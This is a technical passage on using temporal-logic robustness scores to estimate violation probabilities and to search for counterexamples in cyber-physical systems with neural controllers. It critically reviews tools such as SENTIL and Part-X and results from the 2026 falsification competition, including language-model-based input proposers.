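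A high average ρ can also be the wrong goal. Suppose one controller always scores 0.2, while another scores 3 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40%. The second has the higher average, 1.4, but violates the requirement in 40% of runs. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore reward the controller for satisfying the formula, using an automaton with a clock to track what remains to be done. In their simulations, this led to higher satisfaction rates and higher robustness scores than rewards based on robustness. Whatever score the training uses, the share of fresh runs that violate the requirement is the figure to report for the finished controller.

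## Using robustness to estimate the probability of a violation

The sampling loop uses only the sign of ρ. If x of n independent runs violate the requirement, the estimated violation probability is x/n, and a confidence interval can be computed from x and n. Several methods also use the size of ρ, mainly because counting takes very many runs when violations are rare.

### What the count can establish

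SENTIL, the monitoring tool by Quansah and Bonnah, estimates probabilities by counting. It uses the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound to choose the number of runs in advance. With n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs, the estimate is within ε of the true probability with probability at least 1−δ. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the bound requires 18,445 runs, whatever the true probability is.

After the runs, SENTIL computes a Wilson score interval. If a share s of the n runs meets the requirement, the ends of the interval are

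(s + z²/(2n) ± z·√(s(1−s)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. In one case study, a simulated biological clock had to keep oscillating with probability at least 0.8. Quansah and Bonnah describe 100 runs and report an estimate of 0.87, with an interval from 0.83 to 0.91. By their own formula, 100 runs give an interval from 0.79 to 0.92, which does not rule out a value below 0.8. An interval as narrow as theirs takes about 270 runs.

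They also tested how often the 95% interval contains the true probability, using 100 runs per trial. For true probabilities between 5% and 90%, the interval contained it in 93.6% to 96.7% of trials. The interval is less reliable for rarer events. If the true violation probability is 0.1%, a single violation in 100 runs gives an interval that starts at 0.18%, so the interval contains the true value only when no run violates the requirement. This happens about 90% of the time. SENTIL also offers the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is wider but contains the true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever that probability is.

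Even with a reliable interval, showing that violations are rare takes many runs. In another case study, an insulin pump had to keep blood glucose in range for 24 hours with probability at least 99.9%. Quansah and Bonnah simulated 1,000 runs, found a group of patient parameters with too many violations, adjusted the controller and reported that this restored safety for all parameters. But 1,000 new runs without a violation would not be enough to confirm that the pump meets the requirement, since they only support the limit of about 0.3% mentioned earlier. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a violation, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

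### The mean of ρ

In a system with random parts, ρ varies from run to run and so has a probability distribution. Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2013), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models*, proposed describing this distribution by its mean, together with the separate means of the satisfying and the violating runs. If p is the probability that a run satisfies the requirement and ρ is never exactly 0, then

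mean ρ = p × (mean of satisfying runs) + (1−p) × (mean of violating runs).

They tried this on the Schlögl system, a model of four chemical reactions in which the molecule count X settles at a low or a high level by chance. The requirement F[0,10] G[0,15] X≥300 means that, starting at some point in the first 10 time units, X must stay at or above 300 for 15 time units. About 46% of 10,000 runs satisfied it. The mean score was about −53 over all runs, 170 over satisfying runs and −240 over violating ones.

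The two separate means show how far each group of runs is, on average, from the boundary between satisfying and violating the requirement. The probability does not show this, because a system whose molecule count hovers around 300 could also satisfy the requirement 46% of the time, with scores all close to 0. The overall mean of −53 is less informative because it lies far from the scores of both groups.

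Bartocci and colleagues then compared the mean score with the satisfaction probability. The correlation was 0.97 when they varied the rate of one reaction. When they varied the threshold in the formula from 50 to 600, the correlation was 0.84 and the relationship was S-shaped. This is because raising the threshold by 10 lowers the score of every run by 10, so the mean falls steadily, while the probability falls quickly only when the threshold passes a level at which many runs settle.

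They also used mean robustness to design systems. For the Schlögl system, they searched for the reaction rate with the highest mean robustness, penalising rates whose satisfaction probability fell below 0.75. Over ten repetitions, the search took about 3,440 simulated runs on average and always chose a rate near the top of the allowed range, where every run satisfied the requirement. The design chosen for its mean robustness therefore also had a high satisfaction probability, so the experiment does not show what happens when the two measures conflict.

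In a second design experiment, they left the model unchanged and adjusted the time limits in the formula. The model was the repressilator, an artificial genetic clock in which three genes suppress one another in turn. The formula required a protein to alternate between low and high levels. The optimiser chose an upper time limit of 6,993, almost the largest value allowed. This raised the satisfaction probability to 0.9, partly because a later deadline is easier to meet.

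As with the two controllers compared earlier, the system with the higher mean can be the one that fails. A system that scores +10 in 99% of runs and −1 in the other 1% has a mean of 9.89 but sometimes violates its requirement, while one that always scores +0.1 never does. Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge that a system can have a large mean and still have a small probability of satisfying its requirement. For example, a system that scores +1,000 in 1% of runs and −1 in the rest has a mean of about 9.

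The mean bounds the violation probability if the engineer also knows something else about the distribution, such as its maximum or standard deviation. If ρ cannot exceed M, the mean is at most M times the satisfaction probability, because violating runs only lower it. The violation probability is therefore at most 1 − mean/M, which is 1.1% for the system that scores +10 or −1. If the mean is positive, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of σ²/(σ² + mean²), where σ is the standard deviation. This is about 1.2% for the same system.

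Both limits depend on the true mean, but the engineer has only a sample estimate. With 100 runs of this system, there is a 37% chance that every run scores +10. In that case, the sample mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 0, so both formulas would give a violation probability of zero.

### A low quantile with a guarantee

Suppose an engineer sorts the scores of 999 independent runs. A new independent run from the same distribution then scores at least as high as the tenth-smallest of them with probability at least 0.99. The proof uses only the order of the scores:

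1. Together with the new run there are 1,000 runs, all from the same distribution. If no two scores are equal, the new run is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000.
2. The new run scores below the tenth-smallest of the 999 only if it is among the ten lowest of the 1,000.
3. The probability of this is 10/1,000, or 1%.

Equal scores can only reduce this probability. In general, for any distribution of scores, a new run scores at least as high as the k-th smallest of n scores with probability at least 1 − k/(n+1).

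The 99% applies to the whole procedure of drawing 999 runs and then one more, not to each batch of 999. The share of future runs that score below the tenth-smallest score averages 1% across batches, but it exceeds about 1.6% in one batch out of 20. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that this share is at most 1% for the batch in hand can use the fifth-smallest score instead.

If the tenth-smallest score is positive, at most nine of the 999 runs were violations. Counting the violations would also tell us this, but the quantile adds a margin. If the tenth-smallest score for the robot is 0.15 m, a new simulated run passes by at least 0.15 m with probability at least 0.99. A real run then also passes with probability at least 0.99, provided that simulator error always changes the distances by less than 0.15 m.

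The number of runs limits how small a violation probability the engineer can claim, even if every score is far above zero. By this argument, the smallest of 999 scores gives a guarantee of 99.9%, and a guarantee of 99.99% takes at least 9,999 runs.

Conformal prediction applies the same argument to the errors of a predictive model. Suppose a model predicts ρ from the robot's starting position. The engineer takes 999 runs that were not used to train the model and subtracts the actual score from the predicted score for each. If the tenth-largest of these errors is 0.3, a new run scores at least its predicted value minus 0.3 with probability at least 0.99. For a predicted score of 0.8, this lower limit is 0.5. For a predicted score of 0.2, it is −0.1, so a violation is possible.

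This guarantee holds on average over starting positions. The 1% of runs that fall below their limit could all start near the obstacle, where the robot may fail much more often. The guarantee also does not hold if the engineer picks difficult starts, because the new run comes from a different distribution.

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, describe an earlier testing method that uses conformal regression to predict the lowest and highest scores in each region of the input space, then discards the region, accepts it as safe or divides it further. They note that the user must choose how densely to sample the inputs, which can affect the method's performance. A rank argument also covers only a randomly chosen input from the region, and the worst input may score much lower.

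### Risk measures for neural controllers

Risk measures come from finance, where they summarise possible losses. For a temporal requirement, the loss of a run can be −ρ, which is large when the run violates the requirement badly. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) gives the two most common measures, each for a chosen share δ of runs:

- *Value at risk* is the smallest number t for which the loss is at most t with probability at least 1−δ.
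- *Conditional value at risk* is the lowest value, over all t, of t plus 1/δ times the average of max(loss − t, 0). It equals the average loss in the worst share δ of runs.

A lower value means less risk. The table compares the two systems from the discussion of the mean.

| System | Value at risk, δ = 1% | Conditional, δ = 1% | Value at risk, δ = 5% | Conditional, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 in 99% of runs, −1 in 1% | −10 | 1 | −10 | −7.8 |
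| Always +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With δ = 1%, value at risk favours the system that sometimes fails, because it ignores the worst 1% of runs. Conditional value at risk averages those runs and favours the system that never fails. With δ = 5%, conditional value at risk also favours the system that sometimes fails, because the worst 5% of that system's runs include four that score +10 for every one that scores −1. A negative conditional value at risk therefore shows only that the violation probability is below δ, so δ should be no larger than the violation probability the engineer is willing to accept.

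In *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Lindemann and colleagues estimate both measures from data and apply the method to four neural networks that keep a car in its lane in the driving simulator CARLA. They use ρ in place of the exact distance to violation. According to *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021), this gives an upper bound on the risk if the risk measure is monotone, meaning that larger losses never lower it.

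The conditional measure can be hard to estimate. With 1,000 runs and δ = 1%, it is the average of only ten scores, so a single very low score can change it considerably. It also depends on the scale of the signals because it averages the sizes of the scores, so rescaling one signal can reverse the ranking of two controllers without changing any verdict.

### Estimating a rare probability in steps

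The methods described so far cannot measure a probability of one in a million with a few thousand runs. Splitting can, at least under favourable conditions. It uses falling thresholds l₁ > l₂ > … > lₘ = 0 for ρ. A run below one threshold is also below all the higher ones, so

P(ρ<0) = P(ρ<l₁) × P(ρ<l₂, given ρ<l₁) × … × P(ρ<0, given ρ<lₘ₋₁).

Suppose the violation probability is the product of six factors of 0.1 each, or 10⁻⁶. Estimating a probability q from N independent runs gives a typical relative error of √((1−q)/(qN)). With q = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the squared relative error is 0.009. For a product of six independent estimates, the squared relative errors approximately add up to 0.054, so the relative error of the product is about 23%. The six estimates take 6,000 runs in total.

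Plain sampling needs about 19 million runs to reach the same relative error, because n must satisfy 1/(10⁻⁶ × n) = 0.054. With only 6,000 runs, there would be a 99.4% chance that none contained a violation.

The calculation is idealised because it assumes that the engineer can draw independent runs already below each threshold. In practice, the engineer has to generate those runs from earlier ones.

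*Resampling whole runs* starts with 1,000 complete runs and keeps the 100 with the lowest ρ. The program makes a small random change to the starting position and sensor noise of one of these runs and simulates it again from the beginning. It keeps the changed run if ρ is still below the threshold and otherwise keeps a copy of the original. It repeats this until it has 1,000 runs below the first threshold, then moves on to the next threshold. The random changes have to preserve the original distribution of the inputs, so the program must control every random number in the simulation.

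*Splitting partial runs* tracks a score during the simulation. When the score crosses a threshold, the program saves the simulator's state and continues from it several times with new random numbers. This avoids repeating the start of the run. The method only works if the simulator can restore a saved state and the rest of the run still involves randomness. If only the starting position is random, every copy continues identically.

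In both methods, runs with a common ancestor resemble one another, so the error is usually larger than 23%. A practical way to measure the error is to repeat the whole procedure several times with different random numbers and compare the estimates.

### Running scores for "always" and "eventually"

The obvious score to track during a run is the value of ρ on the samples so far. This works well for "always". The running score of G[0,10] d≥3 is the smallest margin so far, so it can only fall. Once it drops below a threshold, it stays below, and at the end of the run it equals the final ρ.

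For "eventually", the running score can only rise, so it cannot be used to measure progress towards a violation. Suppose the robot starts 1 m from the obstacle and has to reach 3 m within 10 s, written F[0,10] d≥3. The running score is the largest margin so far, which is −2 at the start, so every run begins below all the thresholds. A run violates the formula if its score never rises enough within the 10 s.

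The upper end of an interval monitor is the best score the run can still reach, and it is more useful if the engineer knows how fast the system can move. If the distance can grow by at most 2 m/s, a robot that is 1.5 m away with 1 s left can still reach 3.5 m, so its best possible score is 0.5. If it is still 1.5 m away with 0.5 s left, that score is −0.5 and a violation is certain. The best possible score never rises during a run, as splitting requires. Without a speed limit, it would stay high until the deadline and then drop suddenly, leaving no intermediate thresholds to use.

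### When splitting underestimates

Splitting works only when runs approach a violation gradually. If ρ has a plateau, or if a sudden fault takes it straight from +10 to −1, no run has a score in between and the thresholds don't help.

A mixture of gradual and sudden failures is more dangerous because the estimate can look precise while being far too low. Suppose a robot collides with probability 10⁻⁶ because it slowly drifts off course and with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶ because its brakes suddenly fail. The total is 10⁻⁵. If the first stage has 1,000 runs, the chance that any of them includes a brake failure is 0.9%. In most repetitions, the later stages copy and modify runs with drift alone, and small changes to those runs are unlikely to produce a brake failure. The estimates then cluster around 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value. The engineer can avoid this error by listing known faults and estimating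 the violation probability separately for each.

SENTIL offers a form of splitting that chooses its thresholds during the simulation and runs on a graphics processor. Quansah and Bonnah claim that it verified collision-avoidance scenarios with a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ in 8.3 s, 506 times faster than plain sampling on ordinary processors, which took 4,200 s. The difference in hardware could account for much of this gain, because in another of their tests, with 100,000 samples, switching from ordinary processors to the graphics processor reduced the time from about 173 s to 0.31 s.

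They also state that the tool can estimate probabilities as low as 2.01 × 10⁻⁶, about 20 times the 10⁻⁷ in the timing example. This estimate uses 54 thresholds, so on average about 78% of runs pass from one threshold to the next. They give no error bars or repeated estimates for either result. A convincing test would repeat the method many times on a system whose violation probability is known.

### Part-X and the violating share of the input space

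A statistical model of ρ can also be used to estimate which part of the input space leads to violations. Part-X, a method by Pedrielli and colleagues, does this for deterministic systems, where each input x has exactly one score. An input can be a starting state, a fixed parameter or the list of numbers that defines an input signal. The possible inputs form a box with one dimension for each number in x.

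Part-X repeats these steps:

1. Test points spread evenly over each undecided region and fit a Gaussian process to their scores. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested input and gives the prediction a standard deviation.
2. Test more points where the model suggests that the score could be lower than any found so far in the region.
3. Calculate the range of plausible scores over the region. If the whole range is above 0, label the region as satisfying. If the whole range is below 0, label it as violating.
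4. Cut each region that is still undecided into equal parts along a randomly chosen dimension.

For example, a predicted score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a 95% range from about 0.2 to 1.4. If no input in the region has a range that extends lower, the region counts as satisfying. Part-X keeps testing labelled regions and reopens one if new results contradict its label. It stops when it runs out of simulations or when no remaining undecided region is large enough to divide. The estimated share is the volume of the violating regions divided by the volume of the box.

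Part-X uses a separate model for each region, so it can handle scores that jump from one part of the box to another. It can also analyse inputs that a search algorithm has already tested. Counting the failures among those inputs would be misleading, because the algorithm chooses inputs that are likely to fail.

The violating share of the input box's volume equals the probability of a violation only if all inputs in the box are equally likely. If a car's driver rarely uses full throttle, violations at full throttle should get less weight than their share of the volume.

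Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on how much of the box Part-X labels wrongly. The proofs assume that the parameters of the Gaussian process are known, although Part-X has to estimate them from the data. For a region with n tested points, one result limits the error rate to

(ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2·ln n + 1)/n

with probability at least 1−α, where P is a probability assigned to the region and is at most 1. With 40 points and α = 0.05, the limit is at least 0.28. To combine several regions, the proof multiplies one minus this limit for each. For ten such regions, the result holds with a guaranteed probability of at most about 3.5%, which is too low to be useful.

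### Checking the 2026 results

Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 falsification competition to provide 95% confidence bounds for the share of inputs that violate a requirement. Its results date from the 2025 edition, and Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse them in depth, but their report also includes results for uniform random testing, which can serve as a check on the bounds. If a share q of the inputs violates the requirement, uniform testing needs 1/q runs on average to find a violation.

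The table below compares the two for inputs that stay constant within fixed time segments (the competition's instance 2). The intervals in the third column come from the total number of uniform runs over ten attempts.

| Requirement | Mean uniform runs to first violation | Implied violating share (95% interval) | Part-X 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT2: engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 s | 18.8 | 5.3% (2.6–9%) | 11.6–27.7% |
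| AT51: car stays in first gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 20.5 | 4.9% (2.4–8%) | 22.2–58.6% |
| AT52: the same for second gear | 74.1 | 1.3% (0.6–2.3%) | **0–0%** |
| AT54: the same for fourth gear | 47.9 | 2.1% (1.0–3.5%) | 0–7.7% |
| AT6b: speed stays below 50 for 8 s if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s | 472.2 | 0.21% (0.10–0.36%) | 3.4–19.7% |
| NN: levitating magnet settles | 277.2 | 0.36% (0.17–0.62%) | 0–13.6% |
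| AFC27: air-fuel error stays small after a throttle jump | none in 15,000 runs | below 0.02% | 59.0–72.7% |

The intervals overlap only for AT54 and NN. For AT52, Part-X found a violation in all ten trials, after an average of 66.5 runs, yet its upper bound is zero. Rounding probably doesn't explain this, because the competition's table includes other bounds as small as 0.000027.

Different input settings could explain some of the disagreement. Khandait and colleagues do not state exactly how uniform testing represented the inputs, and a different representation would change the violating share. But the AT52 result also conflicts with Part-X's assumptions. If ρ is negative at one input and continuous around it, a small region around that input also violates the requirement, so the violating share cannot be zero.

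The result for AFC27 conflicts with Part-X's own search. Part-X begins with 20 points spread over the whole box. If at least 59% of the box violated the requirement, the chance of 20 random points all satisfying it would be about one in 50 million. Yet half of the ten trials needed 27 or more runs to find their first violation. The competition's validation also confirmed none of the violations that Part-X reported for this requirement.

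A benchmark with an F-16 aircraft leaves little choice of input settings, because the only inputs are three starting angles with fixed ranges. The aircraft must stay above the ground for 15 s. Part-X found no violation in ten trials and gave an upper bound of zero. Four other entries each found violations in all ten attempts, after an average of 46 to 389 runs, although the competition's validation tool does not yet support this model.

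AT52 contains only gear conditions, and the resulting plateau in ρ may explain its zero bound. If all the tested points in a region have the same score, the estimated variance of the Gaussian process is zero, and Part-X treats its prediction as certain. With a violating share of 1.3%, 20 random points would all satisfy the requirement about 77% of the time. Part-X also adds up the volumes of only those regions it labels as violating throughout, so it leaves out small pockets of violations inside larger regions, which could also contribute to the zero bound.

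Until someone resolves these conflicts, Part-X's bounds from this competition are not evidence that a system is safe. Counting violations among uniformly drawn inputs is simpler than using Part-X and needs no model of ρ. If 26 of 2,000 such inputs violated AT52, the 95% interval for the violating share would be about 0.9% to 1.9%, using no more simulations than Part-X was allowed per trial.

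## Using robustness to search for violations by neural controllers

Falsification looks for a single run that violates the requirement instead of estimating how often runs do. The search varies the initial state x₀ and the input signal u to minimize the robustness ρ(φ, M(x₀,u)), where M(x₀,u) is the run that the simulator produces. It can stop at the first run with negative robustness, because any such run is a violation, or *counterexample*.

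### The falsification loop

An input signal has a value at every moment, which is more than any search can choose separately. The engineer therefore describes it by a few *control points*, which are values at fixed times, and a rule for filling the gaps between them. The loop then has five steps:

1. Fix the control points, their permitted ranges and the rule for filling the gaps. Each candidate input is now a list of numbers.
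2. Simulate the system with one such list.
3. Let the monitor compute ρ for the run.
4. If ρ is negative, stop and save the input.
5. Otherwise, use the scores so far to propose another list and return to step 2, until the simulation budget runs out.

If the initial state can vary, the list also includes its values. For the competition's F-16 aircraft, the list contains only three starting angles. The loop uses only the simulator's output, so it doesn't need access to a neural controller's weights.

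*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the loop with the competition's car, which has no neural controller but is easy to follow. The requirement, AT1, is that the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 s. The throttle has seven control points between 0 and 100, and the brake has three between 0 and 325, with each set evenly spaced over 50 s. A candidate input is therefore a list of ten numbers, and ρ is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 s.

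| Throttle | Brake | Highest speed in the first 20 s | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | +0.42 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 120.2 | −0.21 |

The third and fourth throttle points are at 16.7 s and 25 s. With the first input, the throttle starts to fall after 16.7 s, so the car is still just below 120 at 20 s and exceeds 120 shortly afterwards. With the second input, the throttle stays fully open and the car exceeds 120 by 20 s.

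Uniform random sampling found no violation of AT1 in 15,000 simulations in the competition. It rarely draws several high throttle values and several low brake values together. Setting every control point at random to one end of its range makes such combinations much more likely. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, start their searches from these "random corners". With the ten numbers above, a random corner has full throttle at the first four points and no braking at the first two with probability 1/2⁶ = 1/64. The car then behaves as in the second run until 25 s and violates AT1.

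### How search algorithms choose the next input

*Simulated annealing* starts from one input and changes it slightly at random. If ρ falls, the algorithm keeps the change. If ρ rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T decreases during the search. At T = 0.1, it accepts a rise of 0.2 about 14% of the time, and at T = 0.02 almost never. Accepting some worse inputs early helps the search leave a region where every small change raises ρ. ATheNA, the tool that combines ρ with an engineer's scoring function, uses simulated annealing.

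ForeSee uses CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which draws a group of inputs from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, and moves the distribution towards the best ones. It also stretches the distribution in the directions where the good inputs lie. On AT1, the groups would drift towards high throttle and low brake. The algorithm uses only the ranking, so multiplying every score by 100 would change nothing. The scale problem remains, however, because it arises earlier, when ρ compares margins in different units.

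*Bayesian optimisation* fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far, then chooses the next input based on both its predicted score and the uncertainty of that prediction. Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for one input, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.8 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A violation requires a score below zero, which is five standard deviations below the first prediction. The second input is better to simulate because it has about a 9% chance of causing a violation.

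The competition's Bayesian entry, ConBO-LS, is part of the open-source toolbox Ψ-TaLiRo. It handles all of a model's requirements together, under a single simulation budget, because a run that nearly violates one requirement can be informative about another. Kötz and colleagues object that such methods work poorly with many control points and learn only how the score depends on those points, not how the system moves.

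Other tools build a fast imitation of the system, called a *surrogate*, and search that instead. ARIsTEO simulates the real model once and fits a linear formula that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. It searches the formula for an input that causes a violation, then tries that input on the real model. If the real run satisfies the requirement, the tool refits the formula with the new data. FlexiFal trains a decision tree that predicts ρ from the control points. It then tests inputs from a branch with a negative prediction or, if there is none, from the branch whose prediction is closest to zero.

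A third surrogate tool, FReaK, took part in the 2025 competition but not in 2026. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it finds a linear model for a transformed version of the system's state. Because the model is linear, FReaK can compute every state that the surrogate can reach, and a solver can find the reachable run with the lowest ρ. If the real system does not violate the requirement on that input, FReaK retrains the model.

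All these methods choose the complete input before the run starts, whereas CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to choose it piece by piece during the run. One neural network, the actor, reads the current output and picks the next input value. A second network, the critic, estimates the total reward that choice will bring over the rest of the run. A causation monitor provides the reward at each step, so the networks receive feedback throughout the run rather than one score at the end.

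With at most 100 simulations per trial, CRLFal found violations of all ten requirements for the car in all ten trials, taking 31 simulations on average for AT1. It also found violations of CC4, the triple-nested requirement on five cars in a line, in eight of ten trials, while random sampling found none. Its developers did not submit results for either of the competition's neural controllers, so its value for them is still unknown.

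### Using the controller's derivatives

A program can compute exactly how a small change in a neural network's inputs changes its output, which isn't possible for most simulators. *Gray-box* search uses this to look for violations. After each run, it finds the value that determines ρ, calculates how each control point influenced that value, and shifts the control points in the direction that lowers ρ. To trace this influence through the controller, it uses the same method that trains neural networks. For the physical system, it can use a linear approximation around the current run.

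Shakiba Yaghoubi and Georgios Fainekos published an early version in *Gray-Box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2019). They combined the gradient steps with random search and found that the combination outperformed simulated annealing. The competition's steam condenser, with its recurrent neural network, comes from that paper.

Derivatives are also available if a learned formula takes the place of the whole system. Such a proxy is a short program that anyone can differentiate, and it need not reveal how the original works. Kötz and colleagues built one for the levitating magnet and its neural controller together:

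1. Simulate the real system once with random corners.
2. Train a small neural network to predict how fast the state changes.
3. Search for a short formula that imitates this network, using arithmetic, sines, cosines and exponentials.
4. Use the formula's exact derivatives to find the input with the lowest smoothed robustness.
5. Simulate the real system with that input. If it satisfies the requirement, add the run to the data and return to step 2.

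With at most ten simulations per trial, the search found violations of the settling requirement NN in all ten trials, after 3.0 simulations on average. It also found violations of the more lenient version with β = 0.04 in all ten trials, after 2.4 simulations on average. For NNx, which describes the shape of one response, it succeeded in six trials. Kötz and colleagues did not count violations from inputs for which the optimiser had not converged, so the success rate in practice could be higher.

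These figures are not comparable with the competition's. The competition either requires at least 3 s between jumps of the magnet's reference position or allows only three constant segments. Kötz and colleagues let the optimiser change the reference at every time step, which was 0.2 s for the two settling requirements. In their counterexamples, the reference moves so often that the magnet never settles. No controller could keep a magnet within a small tolerance of a target that jumps far away several times a second, so such a violation reveals little about the neural network.

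Their smoothing also needs a check on the real system. They used a soft minimum and maximum with k = 2. The outermost "always" of NN covers 181 time steps, so smoothing it alone can shift the score by up to ln(181)/2, or about 2.6, while the reference only varies between 1 and 3. They therefore computed the exact ρ of every simulated run before accepting a violation.

### How the 2026 competition worked

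Eight tools took part in the 2026 falsification competition: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, Ψ-TaLiRo and GLLMPro, which gets inputs from a language model. Each team ran its tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial, and submitted the violating inputs. Khandait and colleagues compare the tools by how many trials succeeded and how many simulations those trials needed, but not by running time, because the teams used their own machines. Uniform random sampling serves as a baseline.

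The competition has two input formats. In the free format, teams choose their own control points within each model's rules. In the fixed format, inputs are constant within segments of equal length, with three for the magnet and 20 for the steam condenser.

The first table gives the results for the neural controllers in the fixed format. Each entry is the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those trials. A dash means no result is available. SC is the requirement on the condenser's pressure.

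| Search | NN | NN, β = 0.04 | NNx | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10 (277) | – | 8 (457) | – |
| ARIsTEO | 10 (129) | 4 (358) | 10 (142) | 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 (53) | 1 (305) | 10 (228) | 0 |
| ForeSee | 10 (127) | 5 (809) | 0 | 0 |
| GLLMPro | 10 (158) | 10 (170) | – | – |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, Bayesian | 10 (76) | 0 | 10 (144) | 0 |

In the free format, the results are:

| Search | NN | NN, β = 0.04 | NNx | SC |
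|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10 (39) | – | – | – |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA | 10 (198) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FalCAuN | – | – | – | 0 |
| ForeSee | 10 (73) | 9 (326) | 0 | 0 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, Bayesian | 10 (367) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Where random sampling does as well

In the free format, random sampling found a violation of NN in every trial, after 39 simulations on average. ForeSee, ATheNA and the Bayesian search all needed more. ARIsTEO averaged 25, but only over the three trials in which it succeeded. If each of the seven failed trials used its full budget of 1,500 simulations, ARIsTEO needed (7 × 1,500 + 3 × 25)/3 = 3,525 simulations per violation. Only Part-X, which divides the input space into regions, needed fewer simulations than random sampling, with an average of 15.

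In the fixed format, every guided search needs fewer simulations on average than random sampling on NN, but these averages come from only ten trials. The number of simulations a random search needs has a standard deviation about equal to its average, so two sets of ten such searches with the same true average would differ by a factor of two or more about one time in eight. By this standard, the results of ARIsTEO, ForeSee and GLLMPro could be luck, while ATheNA and the Bayesian search are clearly faster.

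For this requirement, ATheNA's score gave 80% of the weight to its developers' function, which rewards a low reference position at 20 s, and 20% to ρ. In the free format, the same function made ATheNA five times slower than random sampling. Prior knowledge that speeds up one search can therefore slow down another for the same controller.

The input format often matters as much as the algorithm. Random sampling violated NN about seven times faster in the free format than in the fixed one, probably because the reference changes only twice in 40 s in the fixed format, which gives the controller only two new positions to settle at. For AT51, the requirement about staying in first gear, random sampling did better in the fixed format, succeeding in all ten trials compared with one of ten in the free format.

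Differences in format probably also explain part of the Bayesian search's poor result on NN in the free format. ConBO-LS begins with 100 sampled points. If these were as likely to violate NN as the baseline's inputs, at least one would do so about 93% of the time, and the average could hardly reach 367. The two searches must therefore have drawn from different sets of signals, which the rules allow because each team can choose its own representation.

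Guided search has a clear advantage when violations are rare but the score leads towards them, as with AT1. Guidance can also fail, as AT6b shows. This requirement limits the car's speed in the first 8 s if its engine speed stays low. In the fixed format, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials, after 472 simulations on average. CRLFal also found one in all ten, after 53 on average, but the Bayesian search succeeded in only six and ARIsTEO in only four.

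Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner. Some tools need tuning for each requirement, and the simulation counts do not include this tuning. FlexiFal's developers, for example, searched by trial and error for the smallest amount of training data with which the tool still succeeded.

### Language models as proposers

A language model can take over step 5 of the loop. GLLMPro sends GPT-5 a prompt with the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier tests. The model returns up to eight new inputs and a short reason for each. A separate program discards inputs that break the rules or repeat an earlier test, and the simulator runs the rest. Only simulated inputs count towards the budget of 1,500.

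In the fixed format, GLLMPro found a violation of AT1 on the first simulation in all ten trials. It was also the only tool to find a violation of the magnet's requirement with β = 0.04 in every trial. On other requirements, it did worse than random sampling. For AT54, which applies the same rule as AT51 to fourth gear, it needed 161 simulations on average, compared with 48 for random sampling. For CC5, another nested requirement on the five cars, it succeeded in seven trials after 251 simulations on average, while random sampling succeeded in all ten after 37.

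Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues developed a similar tool, LLM-Falsifier, outside the competition. It asks for one input at a time and shows the model the ten most recent tests. At the start there are none, so the first input comes from the prompt alone. The full prompt contains:

- the permitted range of each control point and the scores of earlier tests
- the names of the signals and the formula, with instructions to use them
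- the outputs of earlier runs at the times of the control points
- the *critical time* of each earlier run, with the output values at that moment

The critical time is the moment whose value determines ρ. In Run A of the robot example, the robot's obligation to back away begins at 2 s, but the critical time is 4 s, when the distance of 3.2 m determines ρ. The program finds the critical time by following the formula's minimums and maximums down to a single atom.

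The main tests used GPT-5 mini with high reasoning effort and covered 21 requirements in the free format. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier with the tools in the 2025 competition, ranking them by number of successful trials, then by average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties with FReaK, although it was limited to 100 simulations per trial and the other tools to 1,500. In every trial for six of the requirements, its first simulation revealed a violation.

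The results are much weaker for neural controllers. LLM-Falsifier found a violation of NNx on the first simulation in all ten trials, but it found a violation of NN in only one trial, after 97 simulations. It never found a violation of the version with β = 0.04 or of the condenser's requirement. Random sampling needed 39 simulations on average to find a violation of NN in the free format, and at that rate it would find one within 100 simulations in about 93% of trials.

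One of the comparisons with random sampling is also unfair. The paper's table lists random sampling as failing in all ten trials on NNx, the F-16, the condenser and the magnet with β = 0.04, but Khandait and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had assessed random sampling on these four in the free format.

Using fewer simulations does not always save time. On the car, each round with GPT-5 mini took about 82 s. If one simulation takes 2.5 s, as it does for the fuel controller, random sampling could try about 30 inputs in the same time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues therefore recommend their method mainly for systems that are slow to simulate.

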